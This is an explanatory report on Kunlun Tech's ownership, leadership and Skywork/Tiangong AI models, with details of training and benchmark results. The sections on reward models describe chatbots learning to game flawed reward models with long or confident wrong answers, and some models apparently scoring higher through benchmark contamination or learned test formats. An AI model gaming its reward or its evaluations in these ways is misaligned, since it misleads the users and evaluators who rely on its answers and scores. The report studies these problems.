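# Kunlun Tech's leaders and the Skywork and Tiangong AI models

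## Kunlun Tech and the names Tiangong and Skywork

Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维), a Beijing internet company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, makes the Tiangong (天工) and Skywork AI models. Its chairman is now Fang Han (方汉), who is also general manager, a post the English-language press calls chief executive. The company's founder, Zhou Yahui (周亚辉), stepped down as chairman in April 2020, but people often think he still holds the post.

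### From web games to a group of apps

Zhou founded the company in 2008 to make browser games. The timeline on Kunlun Tech's *About Us* page starts with titles such as *Kunlun World* and *Tale of Wuxia*, and the company says it was among the first Chinese developers to sell games abroad. It added mobile games in 2012. On 21 January 2015, its shares began trading on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for growth companies, under the code 300418.

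After the listing, Kunlun Tech began buying into other businesses, including early on the browser company Opera, the gay men's dating app Grindr, and Xianlai Huyu (闲徕互娱), which runs regional Chinese card and board games online. It took Opera public on Nasdaq in 2018. In 2021 it acquired Star Group, the company behind the singing app StarMaker, and brought both Opera and Star Group into its own accounts.

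Kunlun Tech, whose short name in Chinese is 昆仑万维, earned 7.723 billion of its 8.198 billion yuan in 2025 revenue outside China, according to the summary of its annual report, *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026). That was 94% of revenue, up from 91% in 2024.

Kunlun Tech's largest business is Opera, in which it holds a 68.68% stake. Opera makes its money from search and advertising. Its browsers had more than 284 million monthly users at the end of 2025, and Opera GX, a version for gamers, had 34 million. Its 2025 revenue was 4.379 billion yuan, up 28%, according to 虎嗅网's *昆仑万维在抢跑？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. That is a little over half of the group's total.

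StarMaker is much smaller, with revenue of 1.059 billion yuan, down about 4% in 2025. Users sing karaoke, talk in voice rooms and watch live streams, and the app earns money from virtual gifts, memberships and advertising. Its main markets are Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Opera and StarMaker together still supplied about two-thirds of the group's revenue (虎嗅网 gives 75%, which does not match its own figures).

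The fastest-growing business is the AI unit, Tiangong AI, which had revenue of 2.369 billion yuan in 2025, about three and a half times the year before. Much of the unit's business is short dramas, which are series cut into very brief episodes for watching on a phone. Viewers pay to watch them on its DramaWave app, while its FreeReels app is free and carries advertising. *昆仑万维*, a running list of news about the company on the Chinese technology site DoNews, puts short-drama revenue for 2025 at 1.617 billion yuan, which is about two-thirds of Tiangong AI's revenue.

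The dramas are connected to the models. Some have human actors, while AI generates others from script to finished picture. In July 2026, Kunlun Tech announced that AI was producing more than 80% of new releases on DramaWave, according to 金融界's *“妖股”直击* (2026). The unit also includes Mureka, which composes songs from a description or lyrics; Linky, where users chat with invented characters; a school-life game with AI-driven characters, still in development; and office tools.

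Kunlun Tech is also a large investor in other companies. At the end of 2024, its financial assets, chiefly shareholdings, were worth about 10.1 billion yuan, close to half of its total assets. Its holdings include the self-driving company Pony.ai and the database maker PingCAP. It also founded 艾捷科芯, which designs AI processors, and kept a 48.6% stake after outside investors bought in during April 2026.

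### Zhou Yahui and Fang Han

Zhou earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1999 and a master's in optical engineering there in 2006. Between the two degrees, he ran a company called Beijing Huoshen Technology for a little over three years. In November 2005 he took charge of new business at Oak Pacific Interactive (千橡互动), which later became the Chinese social network RenRen. He led another internet firm, Beijing JiNaiTe, for a year before starting Kunlun Tech in March 2008. The browser company Opera gives these dates in its biography of him, *James Yahui Zhou*, which uses his English name.

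Zhou was Kunlun Tech's general manager for its first three years and its chairman for the next nine. He also became chairman and chief executive of Opera in July 2016, then stepped down as chief executive in October 2025 to become its executive chairman. "Chairman Zhou" in an article about Opera therefore refers to his position there, not at Kunlun Tech.

Kunlun Tech's purchase of Grindr made money but ran into political trouble. The company paid $93 million for about 60% of the American app in January 2016 and about $152 million for the rest two years later. In 2019 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government panel that reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security, forced Kunlun Tech to give up the app, and the company agreed to sell it by June 2020. In March 2020 it found a buyer, an investor group called San Vicente Acquisition, for $608.5 million,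 about two and a half times what it had paid. 昆仑万维's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), Kunlun Tech's full annual report for 2024, still lists Grindr among the company's rewarding investments. Kunlun Tech dissolved a leftover subsidiary, Kunlun Grindr Holdings, in 2024.

Fang's background is more technical. Born in January 1974, he studied modern physics at the University of Science and Technology of China and worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of High Energy Physics. He also worked at Turbo Linux, which sold its own version of the open-source operating system Linux, and at AsiaInfo, which supplied software and network systems to telecoms companies. He and Zhou both worked at Oak Pacific Interactive before Kunlun Tech existed. The annual report lists Fang's employers without dates or job titles, so it is unclear what he did at Turbo Linux, the report's only sign of open-source work.

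He has been at Kunlun Tech from the start, having joined in March 2008, the month Zhou became its general manager. *Han Fang*, a profile on the French market-data site Zonebourse, also lists him as a member of Opera's board from 2018 to December 2019. He became general manager in May 2021 and chairman in September 2023, and kept both posts when the board came up for re-election in July 2026, according to 赵's *昆仑万维CEO方汉押注AI业绩怎样？* (2026). The minutes in 昆仑万维's *第六届董事会第二次会议决议公告* (2026) show that he chaired the new board's second meeting on 10 August.

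Neither man's biography includes any research in AI. Both had spent fourteen years in games, apps and acquisitions when the company changed direction.

### The turn to AI

Kunlun Tech says it began researching large language models and image and video generation in 2022. On 15 December that year, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the company openly released five projects. Its timeline lists four of them: a Chinese language model of the same type as OpenAI's GPT-3, a chatbot built on such a model, SkyMusic for music and SkyText for text. The company's motto for the year was "All in AIGC". AIGC, or AI-generated content, is the usual Chinese industry term for generative AI.

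The public chatbot took a few months longer. In February 2023 Kunlun Tech told investors that it would release a Chinese counterpart to ChatGPT within the year with a partner, Singularity AI (奇点智源), and that Opera had already connected its browser to ChatGPT. On 10 April the two companies announced Tiangong 3.5, which they described as the first Chinese language model to show real "emergence", meaning abilities that appear only when a model becomes large enough. They made this claim a month after Baidu had presented its own chatbot, Ernie Bot. An invitation-only test began on 17 April, by which time the name was simply Tiangong.

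In the same year, Kunlun Tech expanded the motto to "All in AGI and AIGC" and made it the core of its strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, although the company uses the term in its own way. In August 2023 the company launched Tiangong AI Search, a search tool that answers in prose, and in February 2024 it expanded the tool into a free general assistant. At its peak that year, the assistant had more than 10 million monthly users and about a tenth as many daily users. Kunlun Tech launched DramaWave and Mureka in the second half of 2024, targeting foreign markets with both from the start.

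According to DoNews, Kunlun Tech sent an internal letter in February 2026 requiring every employee to use AI programming tools, specifically OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The company also made skill with such tools part of performance reviews, with elimination quotas of 5% to 20% for those who fell short.

In August 2026 Kunlun Tech announced that it would sell its 99% stake in Xianlai Huyu, one of its first big acquisitions, for 750 million yuan and leave the regional card-game business to concentrate on AI. That month it also announced a plan to list shares in Hong Kong. 东方财富网's *昆仑万维筹划赴港上市 拟清空所持闲徕互娱股权套现7.5亿元* (2026) reported both plans. The listing still needed approval from shareholders, the Chinese securities regulator and the Hong Kong exchange, and the company warned of major uncertainty, according to 每日经济新闻's *昆仑万维：筹划发行H股股票并在香港联交所主板上市* (2026).

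### Which name means what

Tiangong is Kunlun Tech's Chinese brand and Skywork is its English one. The company has used both names for a business, for models and for an office product, which causes most of the confusion about them.

| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维) | The parent company, with shares in Shenzhen |
| Tiangong AI (天工AI) | Its AI business, including the short-drama apps |
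| Skywork AI | The English name of that business |
| Tiangong models | The company's language models under their Chinese brand |
| Skywork models | Models under the English brand, including most of the text models that it has released openly |
| Skywork Super Agents (天工超级智能体) | An office product that carries out tasks for a user |

Tiangong and Skywork can refer to the same model. In November 2024, Kunlun Tech released two versions of Tiangong 4.0, one for spoken conversation and one for slow, step-by-step reasoning. Their English names are Skywork 4o and Skywork o1. Other Kunlun Tech models have different brands: SkyReels for video, Mureka (formerly SkyMusic) for music, and Matrix for generating scenes that a user can move around in.

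Tiangong's version numbers don't follow the order of release. Tiangong 3.5 came out in April 2023, Tiangong 2.0 in February 2024 and Tiangong 3.0 in April 2024. Tiangong 3.2, released in July 2026, is a version of the agent product, and its number is unrelated to those of the language models.

That product, Skywork Super Agents, dates from May 2025. An agent is a program that plans and carries out a task in several steps. Users can give Skywork Super Agents a request along with documents, pictures or web pages and get back slides, a report, a spreadsheet or a podcast. In February 2026 Kunlun Tech added a Windows version that works on files without uploading them, and SkyClaw, an agent that runs entirely on remote servers and builds on the open-source program OpenClaw. The July release introduced Skywork Tags, which let a team add an agent to its group chats on Slack or on the Chinese services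 Feishu and DingTalk. 金融界 compared the feature to Anthropic's Claude Tag.

Despite its name, the subsidiary Skywork AI Pte. Ltd. mainly runs a music social platform and online games, according to Kunlun Tech. Its 2024 revenue of 1.658 billion yuan could easily be mistaken for sales of AI. The subsidiary whose stated business is developing AI technology, 北京天工智力科技有限公司, had revenue of under 17 million yuan that year.

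Baidu's Kunlun chips, KunlunX AI and the Tiangong robot have no connection with Kunlun Tech.

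## Ownership, board posts and who runs the AI unit

Zhou Yahui controls Kunlun Tech's shareholder votes and heads its AI unit, while Fang Han chairs the board and manages the company.

| Authority | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the votes | Zhou, with an allied partnership | Deciding shareholder meetings, which elect the directors |
| Chairing the board | Fang | Leading the directors, who set strategy and appoint the general manager |
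| Managing the company | Fang, as general manager | Running it from day to day |
| Heading the AI unit | Zhou, as chairman and chief executive of Tiangong AI | Running one business within the group |

This puts Zhou both above and below Fang, because Zhou's votes can decide who sits on the board, but the board also oversees the business he runs. In its annual report for 2024, 昆仑万维 says its board controls the group's strategy and appoints a chief executive for each line of business. The listed parent company employed only 70 of the group's 2,117 people at the end of 2024, and the rest worked for subsidiaries.

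### How 26.67% gives control

At the end of 2025, Zhou owned 11.56% of Kunlun Tech in his own name, and the limited partnership Yingrui Shiji (盈瑞世纪) owned another 15.11%. The company lists the two as acting in concert, so they count as a single voting bloc. Together they held 26.67%, or about 335 million shares, according to the company's summary of its 2025 annual report.

A bloc of that size could lose a vote if everyone else opposed it, but the other holdings are small and scattered. The next largest holder is Li Qiong (李琼), with 7.67%. The company does not list her as an ally of Zhou. She took over his promise not to sell the shares for a time, so they seem to have come from him. A Hong Kong clearing company follows with 1.62%, and six index funds with about 5% between them complete the top ten. Kunlun Tech had 151,865 shareholders, and no class of shares carries extra votes.

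Few of these shareholders vote. At the four shareholder meetings in 2024, turnout ranged from 13% to just under 18% of all shares. The bloc held about 27% at the time, so Zhou and the partnership cannot both have voted all their shares. Zhou's own stake of about 12% equaled at least two-thirds of the votes cast at each meeting, so he didn't need the partnership's help.

On 24 December 2025, Kunlun Tech's shareholders voted to let a subsidiary use the company's bank credit line, with the company guaranteeing the debt. Small investors cast 67% of their votes against the proposal and 32% for it, but it passed with 92% of all votes. These figures come from FilingReader's *Kunlun Tech shareholders approve subsidiary guarantees for 2026* (2025), a machine-written summary of the company's filing. They are consistent with Zhou voting his 145 million shares in favour and neither the partnership nor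 Li voting. In that case, Zhou's shares alone would have made up 88% of the votes cast.

The bloc's percentage has since fallen slightly because Kunlun Tech issued new shares to staff. The company's August 2026 filing on its articles of association gives a new total of 1.285 billion shares. If Zhou and the partnership still hold the same number of shares, they now own about 26.1%. The planned Hong Kong listing could reduce that to about 23%, still far more than any other shareholder has.

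Zhou and the partnership have promised not to sell any shares before July 2029. Zhou also promised to spend his after-tax dividends for 2023 to 2027 on buying more shares, but the board proposed no cash dividend for 2024 or 2025. Only 200,000 of his shares secure a debt, so he is unlikely to lose control to a lender.

### Changes of post since 2008

Zhou has moved on and off the board while remaining the controlling shareholder. The dates below come mostly from Opera's biography of him and Kunlun Tech's 2024 annual report.

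| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2008 | Zhou becomes general manager and a director |
| March 2011 | Zhou becomes chairman and gives up the post of general manager |
| April 2020 | Zhou steps down as chairman but remains a director |
| 17 July 2020 | Fang joins the board |
| May 2021 | Zhou leaves the board, and Fang becomes general manager on 31 May |
| 11 September 2023 | Fang becomes chairman |
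| October 2025 | Zhou moves from chief executive to executive chairman at Opera |
| 19 December 2025 | Kunlun Tech nominates Zhou as a director again |
| 27 March 2026 | Zhou appears in public as chairman and chief executive of Tiangong AI |
| 10 July 2026 | Shareholders elect a new board without Zhou, and Fang keeps both his posts |

Someone else held the chair between Zhou and Fang, probably Jin Tian (金天), at least toward the end. Jin became board secretary in June 2016, taking over duties that Zhou had been covering while chairman, according to Kunlun Tech's board minutes from that month. In August 2023 Jin signed the half-year report, 昆仑万维's *2023 年半年度报告* (2023), as the person responsible for the company. Fang was already general manager, so Jin most likely signed as chairman. By April 2024, Fang was signing in that role, in 昆仑万维's *2023 年年度报告* (2024).

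Opera and Kunlun Tech give no reasons for the changes between 2020 and 2023. Huang Guoqiang, a venture capital investor who had been a director since 2016, resigned in December 2025 for personal reasons, and the board nominated Zhou to return as his replacement. Managers and employee representatives may fill no more than half of the seats, and Zhou's appointment kept the board within that limit, according to FilingReader's *Kunlun Tech announces board changes, secures 70m yuan credit facility* (2025).

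His new term was to begin once shareholders approved it at their first meeting of 2026. They held that meeting before 13 April, when Fang chaired the second (昆仑万维, *2026 年第二次临时股东会决议公告*, 2026). Zhou was therefore back on the board for only a few months.

### The board elected in July 2026

Shareholders chose six directors on 10 July, and Lü Jie (吕杰) took a seventh seat as the employees' representative, the Chinese technology site ITBear reported in *昆仑万维完成换届方汉身兼两职* (2026). Lü is also deputy general manager and board secretary, the officer who handles the company's disclosures and meetings. She has worked in the company's securities department since 2017. Zhang Wei (张为), who came from the accounting firm Ernst & Young in 2019, stayed on as head of finance but is not known to have a board seat.

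Liu Xiaoyu (刘晓宇), who chairs an electric vehicle company, joined the board on 27 September 2023, according to Kunlun Tech's 2024 annual report. ITBear described both him and Pang Jilei (庞基磊) as new directors, but only Pang was new. Liu joined the audit committee in December 2025, when Huang left.

ITBear gave no reason for Zhou's departure. It didn't end his role in the AI business, which he still headed that month.

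Fang's authority comes from his posts, not from ownership. In April 2024 the board voted to delegate authority over certain outside transactions to the chairman. Neither Fang nor any other director or senior manager held Kunlun Tech shares at the end of 2024. The company paid Fang 1.34 million yuan that year.

### How the AI unit came together

Tiangong AI is a business made up of several companies. Kunlun Tech controls one of them, Skywork AI Inc., which in turn controls 北京天工智盈科技有限公司, a Beijing company the group set up in 2024. Tiangong AI also includes Skywork AI Pte. Ltd., a Singapore-based company that dates from July 2021.

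According to labindex's *Skywork*, an entry in an online directory of AI labs, part of the business came from Singularity AI (奇点智源), Kunlun Tech's partner in launching the first Tiangong model. Kunlun Tech reportedly bought Singularity AI for $160 million and combined it with Star Group, StarMaker's owner, to form the Singapore company. This would explain why that company's main business is music and games.

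The directory is a weak source for a purchase of this size. It gives no date and does not name the sellers, so it doesn't show whether Zhou had an interest in the deal. Kunlun Tech's 2024 annual report does confirm that a company called Singularity AI Technology Limited belonged to the group, which dissolved it that year.

Kunlun Tech recruited the computer scientist Yan Shuicheng (颜水成) to lead its research. He had been chief scientist at Sea Group, a Singapore internet company. labindex lists him and Zhou as co-chief executives of Skywork. It also lists Tianwen Wei as lead researcher for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and Chris Yuhao Liu as a researcher on reward models, which score other models' answers.

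Yan's name also appears on two of the 2024 papers featured on the company's *2050 Research* page. 2050 Research is a unit for long-term work on AGI, focused on agents and new types of general-purpose AI model. It recruits in Singapore and pays doctoral students a salary of 6,000 Singapore dollars a month to split their time between the company and local universities.

Yan may no longer be co-chief executive. On 27 March 2026 Kunlun Tech presented three new models at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. *2026中关村论坛:昆仑万维发布三大世界级AI模型 构建“3+1”AGI生态架构* (李, 2026) gave Zhou's title there as chairman and chief executive of Tiangong AI and did not mention Yan. The company's chief scientist, Cheng Yu (成宇), a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, explained the models' technical advances at the event. labindex's entry is undated, so its list of co-chief executives could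 predate the forum.

Zhou also presented the whole group's 2026 strategy at the conference, while Fang spoke about how AI would make content cheaper and easier to create. Zhou's role therefore seems to go beyond running one unit. He had stepped down as Opera's chief executive five months earlier, which may have left him more time for AI, although Opera's biography of him doesn't connect the two changes.

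### Two deals while Zhou was off the board

Zhou had no board seat in June 2025, when Kunlun Tech approved two deals that helped finance the group. Both were related-party transactions, meaning deals between a listed company and its controller, managers or entities tied to them. Companies must disclose such deals because the people who influence the terms may also benefit from them.

In the first, Kunlun Tech arranged to borrow up to 200 million yuan from the Beijing branch of Hang Seng Bank. Zhou personally guaranteed the credit line and, according to Kunlun Tech's board minutes of 5 June 2025, charged no fee. The terms favoured the company rather than Zhou, its controller. They also show that Kunlun Tech drew on Zhou's own credit when he was neither a director nor a manager of the parent company.

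The second deal brought in the Kunlun Fund, an investment fund in which Kunlun Tech is a partner. The fund planned to invest in Skywork AI Inc. and began by making an interest-free loan of 200 million yuan to that company's Beijing subsidiary. The fund can convert the loan into shares. According to Kunlun Tech's board minutes of 25 June 2025, lending first would get the money to the business sooner.

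The loan earns no interest, so the fund's return depends on the price at which it can convert the loan. A low price would give it a larger share of the AI business at the expense of Kunlun Tech's other shareholders. The price is not in the minutes. The stake would probably be small in any case. According to labindex, Skywork was worth about $2 billion in March 2025, and at that valuation 200 million yuan would buy less than 2%.

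This deal is weaker evidence of Zhou's influence than the guarantee is. The minutes treat the fund as a related party because Kunlun Tech itself holds a stake in it, and they do not mention Zhou.

### What limits the controlling shareholder

Directors vouch for the accuracy of Kunlun Tech's annual report and accept legal liability for it. A controlling shareholder who is not a director can influence the company's decisions without vouching for the report. Disclosure, independent directors and shareholder votes are meant to reduce the risk from this influence.

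The company published the board's decisions on both June 2025 deals the same day the board made them. Before the full board voted, each deal was reviewed by the independent directors, who have no other job at the company and no ties to its main shareholders that could affect their judgement. That November, Wu Rui, who has a doctorate in business administration, replaced Li Donghong, a professor at Tsinghua University, as one of the three independent directors. Wu owned no shares and had no ties to major shareholders or managers, according to FilingReader's *Kunlun Tech appoints new independent director, shareholders approve resolutions* (2025).

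The board shows little sign of disagreement. It approved both deals by seven votes to none. In 2024 all seven directors took part in all twelve board meetings, eleven of them remotely, and none raised an objection. Directors may settle their differences before a vote, so this record doesn't prove that they failed to challenge management. A separate supervisory board monitored the directors that year, but its three members were employees from the IT and finance departments.

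Shareholder votes could be a stronger check on related-party deals, because Chinese rules bar shareholders from voting on deals in which they have an interest. But neither of the June deals, each worth about 1.4% of the company's net assets, needed such a vote. Zhou can vote on ordinary business. The company counts small investors' votes separately, but this gives them no veto, as the December 2025 result showed.

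Small investors would also struggle to elect an independent director of their own. Kunlun Tech's draft rules for independent directors, which would take effect after a Hong Kong listing, let holders of 1% of the shares nominate candidates. They also require cumulative voting when more than one such seat is open, which gives each shareholder as many votes per share as there are seats and lets them cast all of those votes for one candidate. With four seats open, a group would need just over a fifth of the shares voted to be sure of winning one. In December 2025, shareholders other than Zhou appear to have accounted for only 12% of the shares voted.

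In October 2020, Zhou promised not to compete with Kunlun Tech, to keep related-party deals to a minimum and at market prices, and not to interfere in how the company uses its money. He also promised to compensate it for losses if he broke his commitments on competition or related-party deals. The company said in its 2024 annual report that he was keeping these promises and that its business, staff and finances were fully independent of him. The company's independence from Zhou is harder to judge now that he runs the AI business at the centre of its strategy.

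In August 2026 Kunlun Tech proposed adding a fourth independent director and called a shareholder vote for the 26th (昆仑万维, *关于召开2026年第四次临时股东会通知的公告*, 2026). Its draft board rules for after the Hong Kong listing provide for eight directors, so independents would then hold half the seats.

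## What the models are and how open they are

Kunlun Tech has released language, reward, video and world models for anyone to download, but some releases include more than others. People can use the most restricted models only through an app or a paid interface. An open-weight model comes with its parameters, the numbers set during training, so others can run and adapt it. Some releases add part of the training data. The fullest releases also include the code and intermediate versions, which let outsiders repeat the work and study how the model changed during training.

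| What outsiders get | Kunlun Tech's models |
|---|---|
| An app or paid interface | Skywork Super Agents, Mureka |
| Weights | Skywork-MoE, Skywork-R1V, Skywork-SWE-32B, Skywork-Reward-V2, Matrix-Game 4.0 |
| Weights and some training data | Skywork-13B, the first Skywork-Reward models |
| Weights, data, code and intermediate versions | None in full |

Two models come close to the last level of openness. The Skywork-13B release includes intermediate versions of the model but only a small part of its training data, while the Skywork-OR1 release includes the data and code for its final stage of training.

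The company's own licence, the Skywork Community License, allows commercial use without a further application, according to Skywork's notice for its video model SkyReels-V2. Users must follow the licence's terms, and the company accepts no responsibility for problems arising from use of the model. Skywork's page of intermediate Skywork-13B versions lists the same licence.

Models built on another company's weights are also subject to that company's terms. Four of the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including the two best, are built on Meta's Llama. Llama's licence requires companies to get separate permission from Meta if they had more than 700 million monthly users when that version of Llama came out.

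### Skywork-13B

Skywork-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, came out in October 2023. It is now far behind current models, but *Skywork: A More Open Bilingual Foundation Model* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how Kunlun Tech trained it. The paper also criticises developers who publish weights but withhold what others need to reproduce them. The author list ends with Yan Shuicheng, Fang Han and Zhou Yahui, although it doesn't show what each contributed.

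The team released the model, versions of it saved during training, and 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The released text was about 2.5% of the full collection, SkyPile, which held more than 6 trillion tokens.

Training used 3.2 trillion tokens, about half English and two-fifths Chinese, and took 39 days on 512 Nvidia A800 chips. The first stage used general text. The team planned to stop at 2 trillion tokens but added another trillion because the model was still improving. The second stage used about 130 billion tokens and mixed in school exercises, exam questions and coding problems, whose share rose from 10% to 40%.

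The finished model scored 62.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 55.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both scores were the highest among the similar-sized open models in the paper's comparison.

When Wei and colleagues trained an early version of the model on just 1 billion tokens of these exercises, its GSM8K score rose from 6.9% to 40.7%, and its score on the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval rose from 28.3% to 50.8%. But it became worse at predicting ordinary web text in both languages. The researchers warned that this kind of targeted training can make a model look more capable than it is.

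### Testing for benchmark questions in the training data

The team then looked for signs that other developers had trained on benchmark questions. GSM8K has official training questions and separate test questions, which makes a comparison possible:

1. Give the model questions and solutions from the training set, and measure its loss, or how badly it predicts each next token. Familiar text gives a lower loss.
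2. Do the same with the test set.
3. Do the same with new questions that GPT-4 wrote in the style of GSM8K.
4. Compare the three losses, which should be about equal if the model has seen none of the questions.

A much lower loss on the training questions than on the test questions suggests that the developer trained on the former. A much lower loss on the test questions than on the new ones suggests that the test itself leaked. These are five of the fourteen results:

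| Model | Training questions | Test questions | New questions | Test minus training | Test minus new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.36 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.39 | −0.51 |

Qwen-14B and Baichuan2-13B appear to have been trained on the GSM8K training questions or something very close to them. Those questions exist for training, so using them isn't cheating in itself, but it makes comparisons with other models unfair. Aquila2-34B is the most suspicious case because the test questions were also much easier for it than the new ones.

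Skywork-13B passes the test, but the test can't rule out training on similar questions, which would lower all three losses together. Its losses are all around 1.0, compared with about 1.4 for LLaMA-13B. The second training stage probably explains much of this gap, because the model's own paper describes the exercises used in that stage as closely related to GSM8K and other benchmarks.

### Skywork-MoE

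In June 2024 the company released Skywork-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that has 146 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 16 small networks, called experts, and a gate that gives every expert a probability for the current token. The two most probable experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. This saves computation but not memory, since all 146 billion parameters must still be loaded.

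Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built Skywork-MoE from an in-house version of Skywork-13B trained on an extra 2 trillion tokens. They copied the relevant part of each layer 16 times, then continued training so that the copies could specialise.

In earlier trials, the gate often gave all experts nearly the same probability. The team fixed this by rescaling the gate's raw scores to a standard spread before turning them into probabilities. For each layer, it also adjusted how strongly training pushed the gate to divide work evenly among the experts.

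In small-scale experiments, a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch matched one copied from an existing model with 100 billion training tokens and beat it with 300 billion. Wei and colleagues recommend starting from scratch when the new model's training budget is at least twice the original's.

Skywork-MoE scored 77.4% on MMLU, up from 62.7% for Skywork-13B. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese rival that used 21 billion parameters per token, scored 78.5%.

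### The first reward models and RewardBench

Skywork's reward models matter more for alignment research than its language models do. Developers commonly train a chatbot by having a reward model score its answers and then adjusting the chatbot to score higher. If the reward model scores long or confident answers above correct ones, the chatbot can learn to give long or confident answers even when they are wrong.

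A reward model learns from preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Skywork's models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between the two answers' scores into the probability that people would prefer one to the other. A lead of 2 points, for example, means a probability of 88%. Training raises this probability for the answers labeled better.

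In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected about 80,000 preference pairs from 378,000 in public datasets and released them with two reward models. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench, the standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer.

RewardBench's maintainers then found that the training data overlapped with their test. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert traced the overlap to prompts that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had generated for a public dataset called Magpie Ultra. He thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the test's prompts and that the model had then reproduced them. He called the overlap unintentional.

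The maintainers' script searches for sequences of at least seven words that appear in both sets of prompts. It matched 5,402 Skywork prompts to 673 prompts in RewardBench, over a fifth of the benchmark. Of those 673 prompts, 530 were maths and coding tasks.

The Skywork team removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, released the cleaned dataset as version 0.2 and retrained both models. The number of matching training prompts fell to 445. The 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 93.8% to 94.3% and the smaller model's from 92.5% to 93.1%, whereas both should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Removing every remaining match made almost no difference to the scores.

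The overlap was real, but it probably wasn't why Skywork ranked first. Liu and colleagues also found 15,349 matching prompts in Preference 700K, a dataset that many other developers use.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

For the second generation, released in July 2025, the team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% of the pairs contain AI-written prompts or answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and AI models checked the labels in two stages.

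The first stage covered about 1 million pairs. Language models tagged each prompt with its task type, how subjective it was and what a good answer needed. Human annotators then judged a small set of pairs. They used search engines and AI tools but made the final decisions themselves. Language models then labelled many more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. They then found pairs similar to those the model got wrong, labelled them and trained it again, repeating the process eight times.

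The second stage was automatic. The best reward model from the first stage checked the existing labels on the remaining pairs, and language models reviewed those it disagreed with. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided a further check. This left about 26 million pairs.

People labelled very little of the data directly. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all, which is at most 0.3% of the total. But in a test of one round, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone.

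The annotators followed set criteria for each pair instead of their own preferences and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences.

The team trained eight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The best, an experimental model marked 40M, was also trained on some of the 14 million rejected pairs after the team swapped their labels. The table compares three of the new models with Skywork's previous best model and INF-ORM, the strongest previous open model in the paper. It shows four of the seven benchmarks included in the average.

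| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Reward-V2 8B (Qwen3) | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Reward-V2 8B (Llama 3.1) | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| Reward-V2 8B (Llama 3.1), 40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

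RM-Bench tests whether a model can ignore style and recognise a factual error, so the gain on that benchmark is especially relevant to alignment. Even the version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2, higher than INF-ORM.

Zhilin Wang, who has built competing reward models, was suspicious of how large these gains were. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), he noted that the knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an odd instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. He removed the instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which answer is correct.

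The 40M model's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models lost only 4.6 to 5.9 points, and the ordinary Llama version of Reward-V2 scored 70.1%, higher than the 40M model. This suggests that the 40M model had learned the format of the benchmark. But the test used only 154 questions, and Wang did not consider it proof that the training set contained benchmark data.

The Skywork team removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. It later searched both prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words and found no further contamination. Such searches can miss a reworded question. As of July 2025, outsiders couldn't check because the team had not released the 40 million pairs and had no plans to, according to Wang.

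Wang proposed benchmarks with secret questions as one remedy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewording public questions helps only for a while, since the new versions can also end up in training data.

Wang also complained that the team hadn't tested whether the reward models improved a chatbot. A later version of the paper added such a test, and the work appeared as *Human-AI Curation Synergy* at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

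### Reasoning and vision models in 2025

Skywork also released models for reasoning, programming and understanding images in 2025. The scores here come from its own technical reports.

Skywork-OR1, from May, improved on reasoning models that DeepSeek had released. The team used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for answers to maths and coding problems that a program verified as correct. This raised the 32-billion-parameter version's average score on two maths competitions and a coding benchmark from 57.8% to 72.8%.

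The R1V series added images to Skywork's reasoning models. The first version, in March, connected an image-processing network to a reasoning model and scored 69.0% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. R1V2 reached 73.6% in April after reinforcement learning that combined fixed rules with a reward model, and R1V3 reached 76.0% in July after more reinforcement learning. R1V4, late in the year, was trained on fewer than 30,000 examples to edit images and search the web while reasoning. It scored 66.1% on MMSearch, a test of searching with pictures and text.

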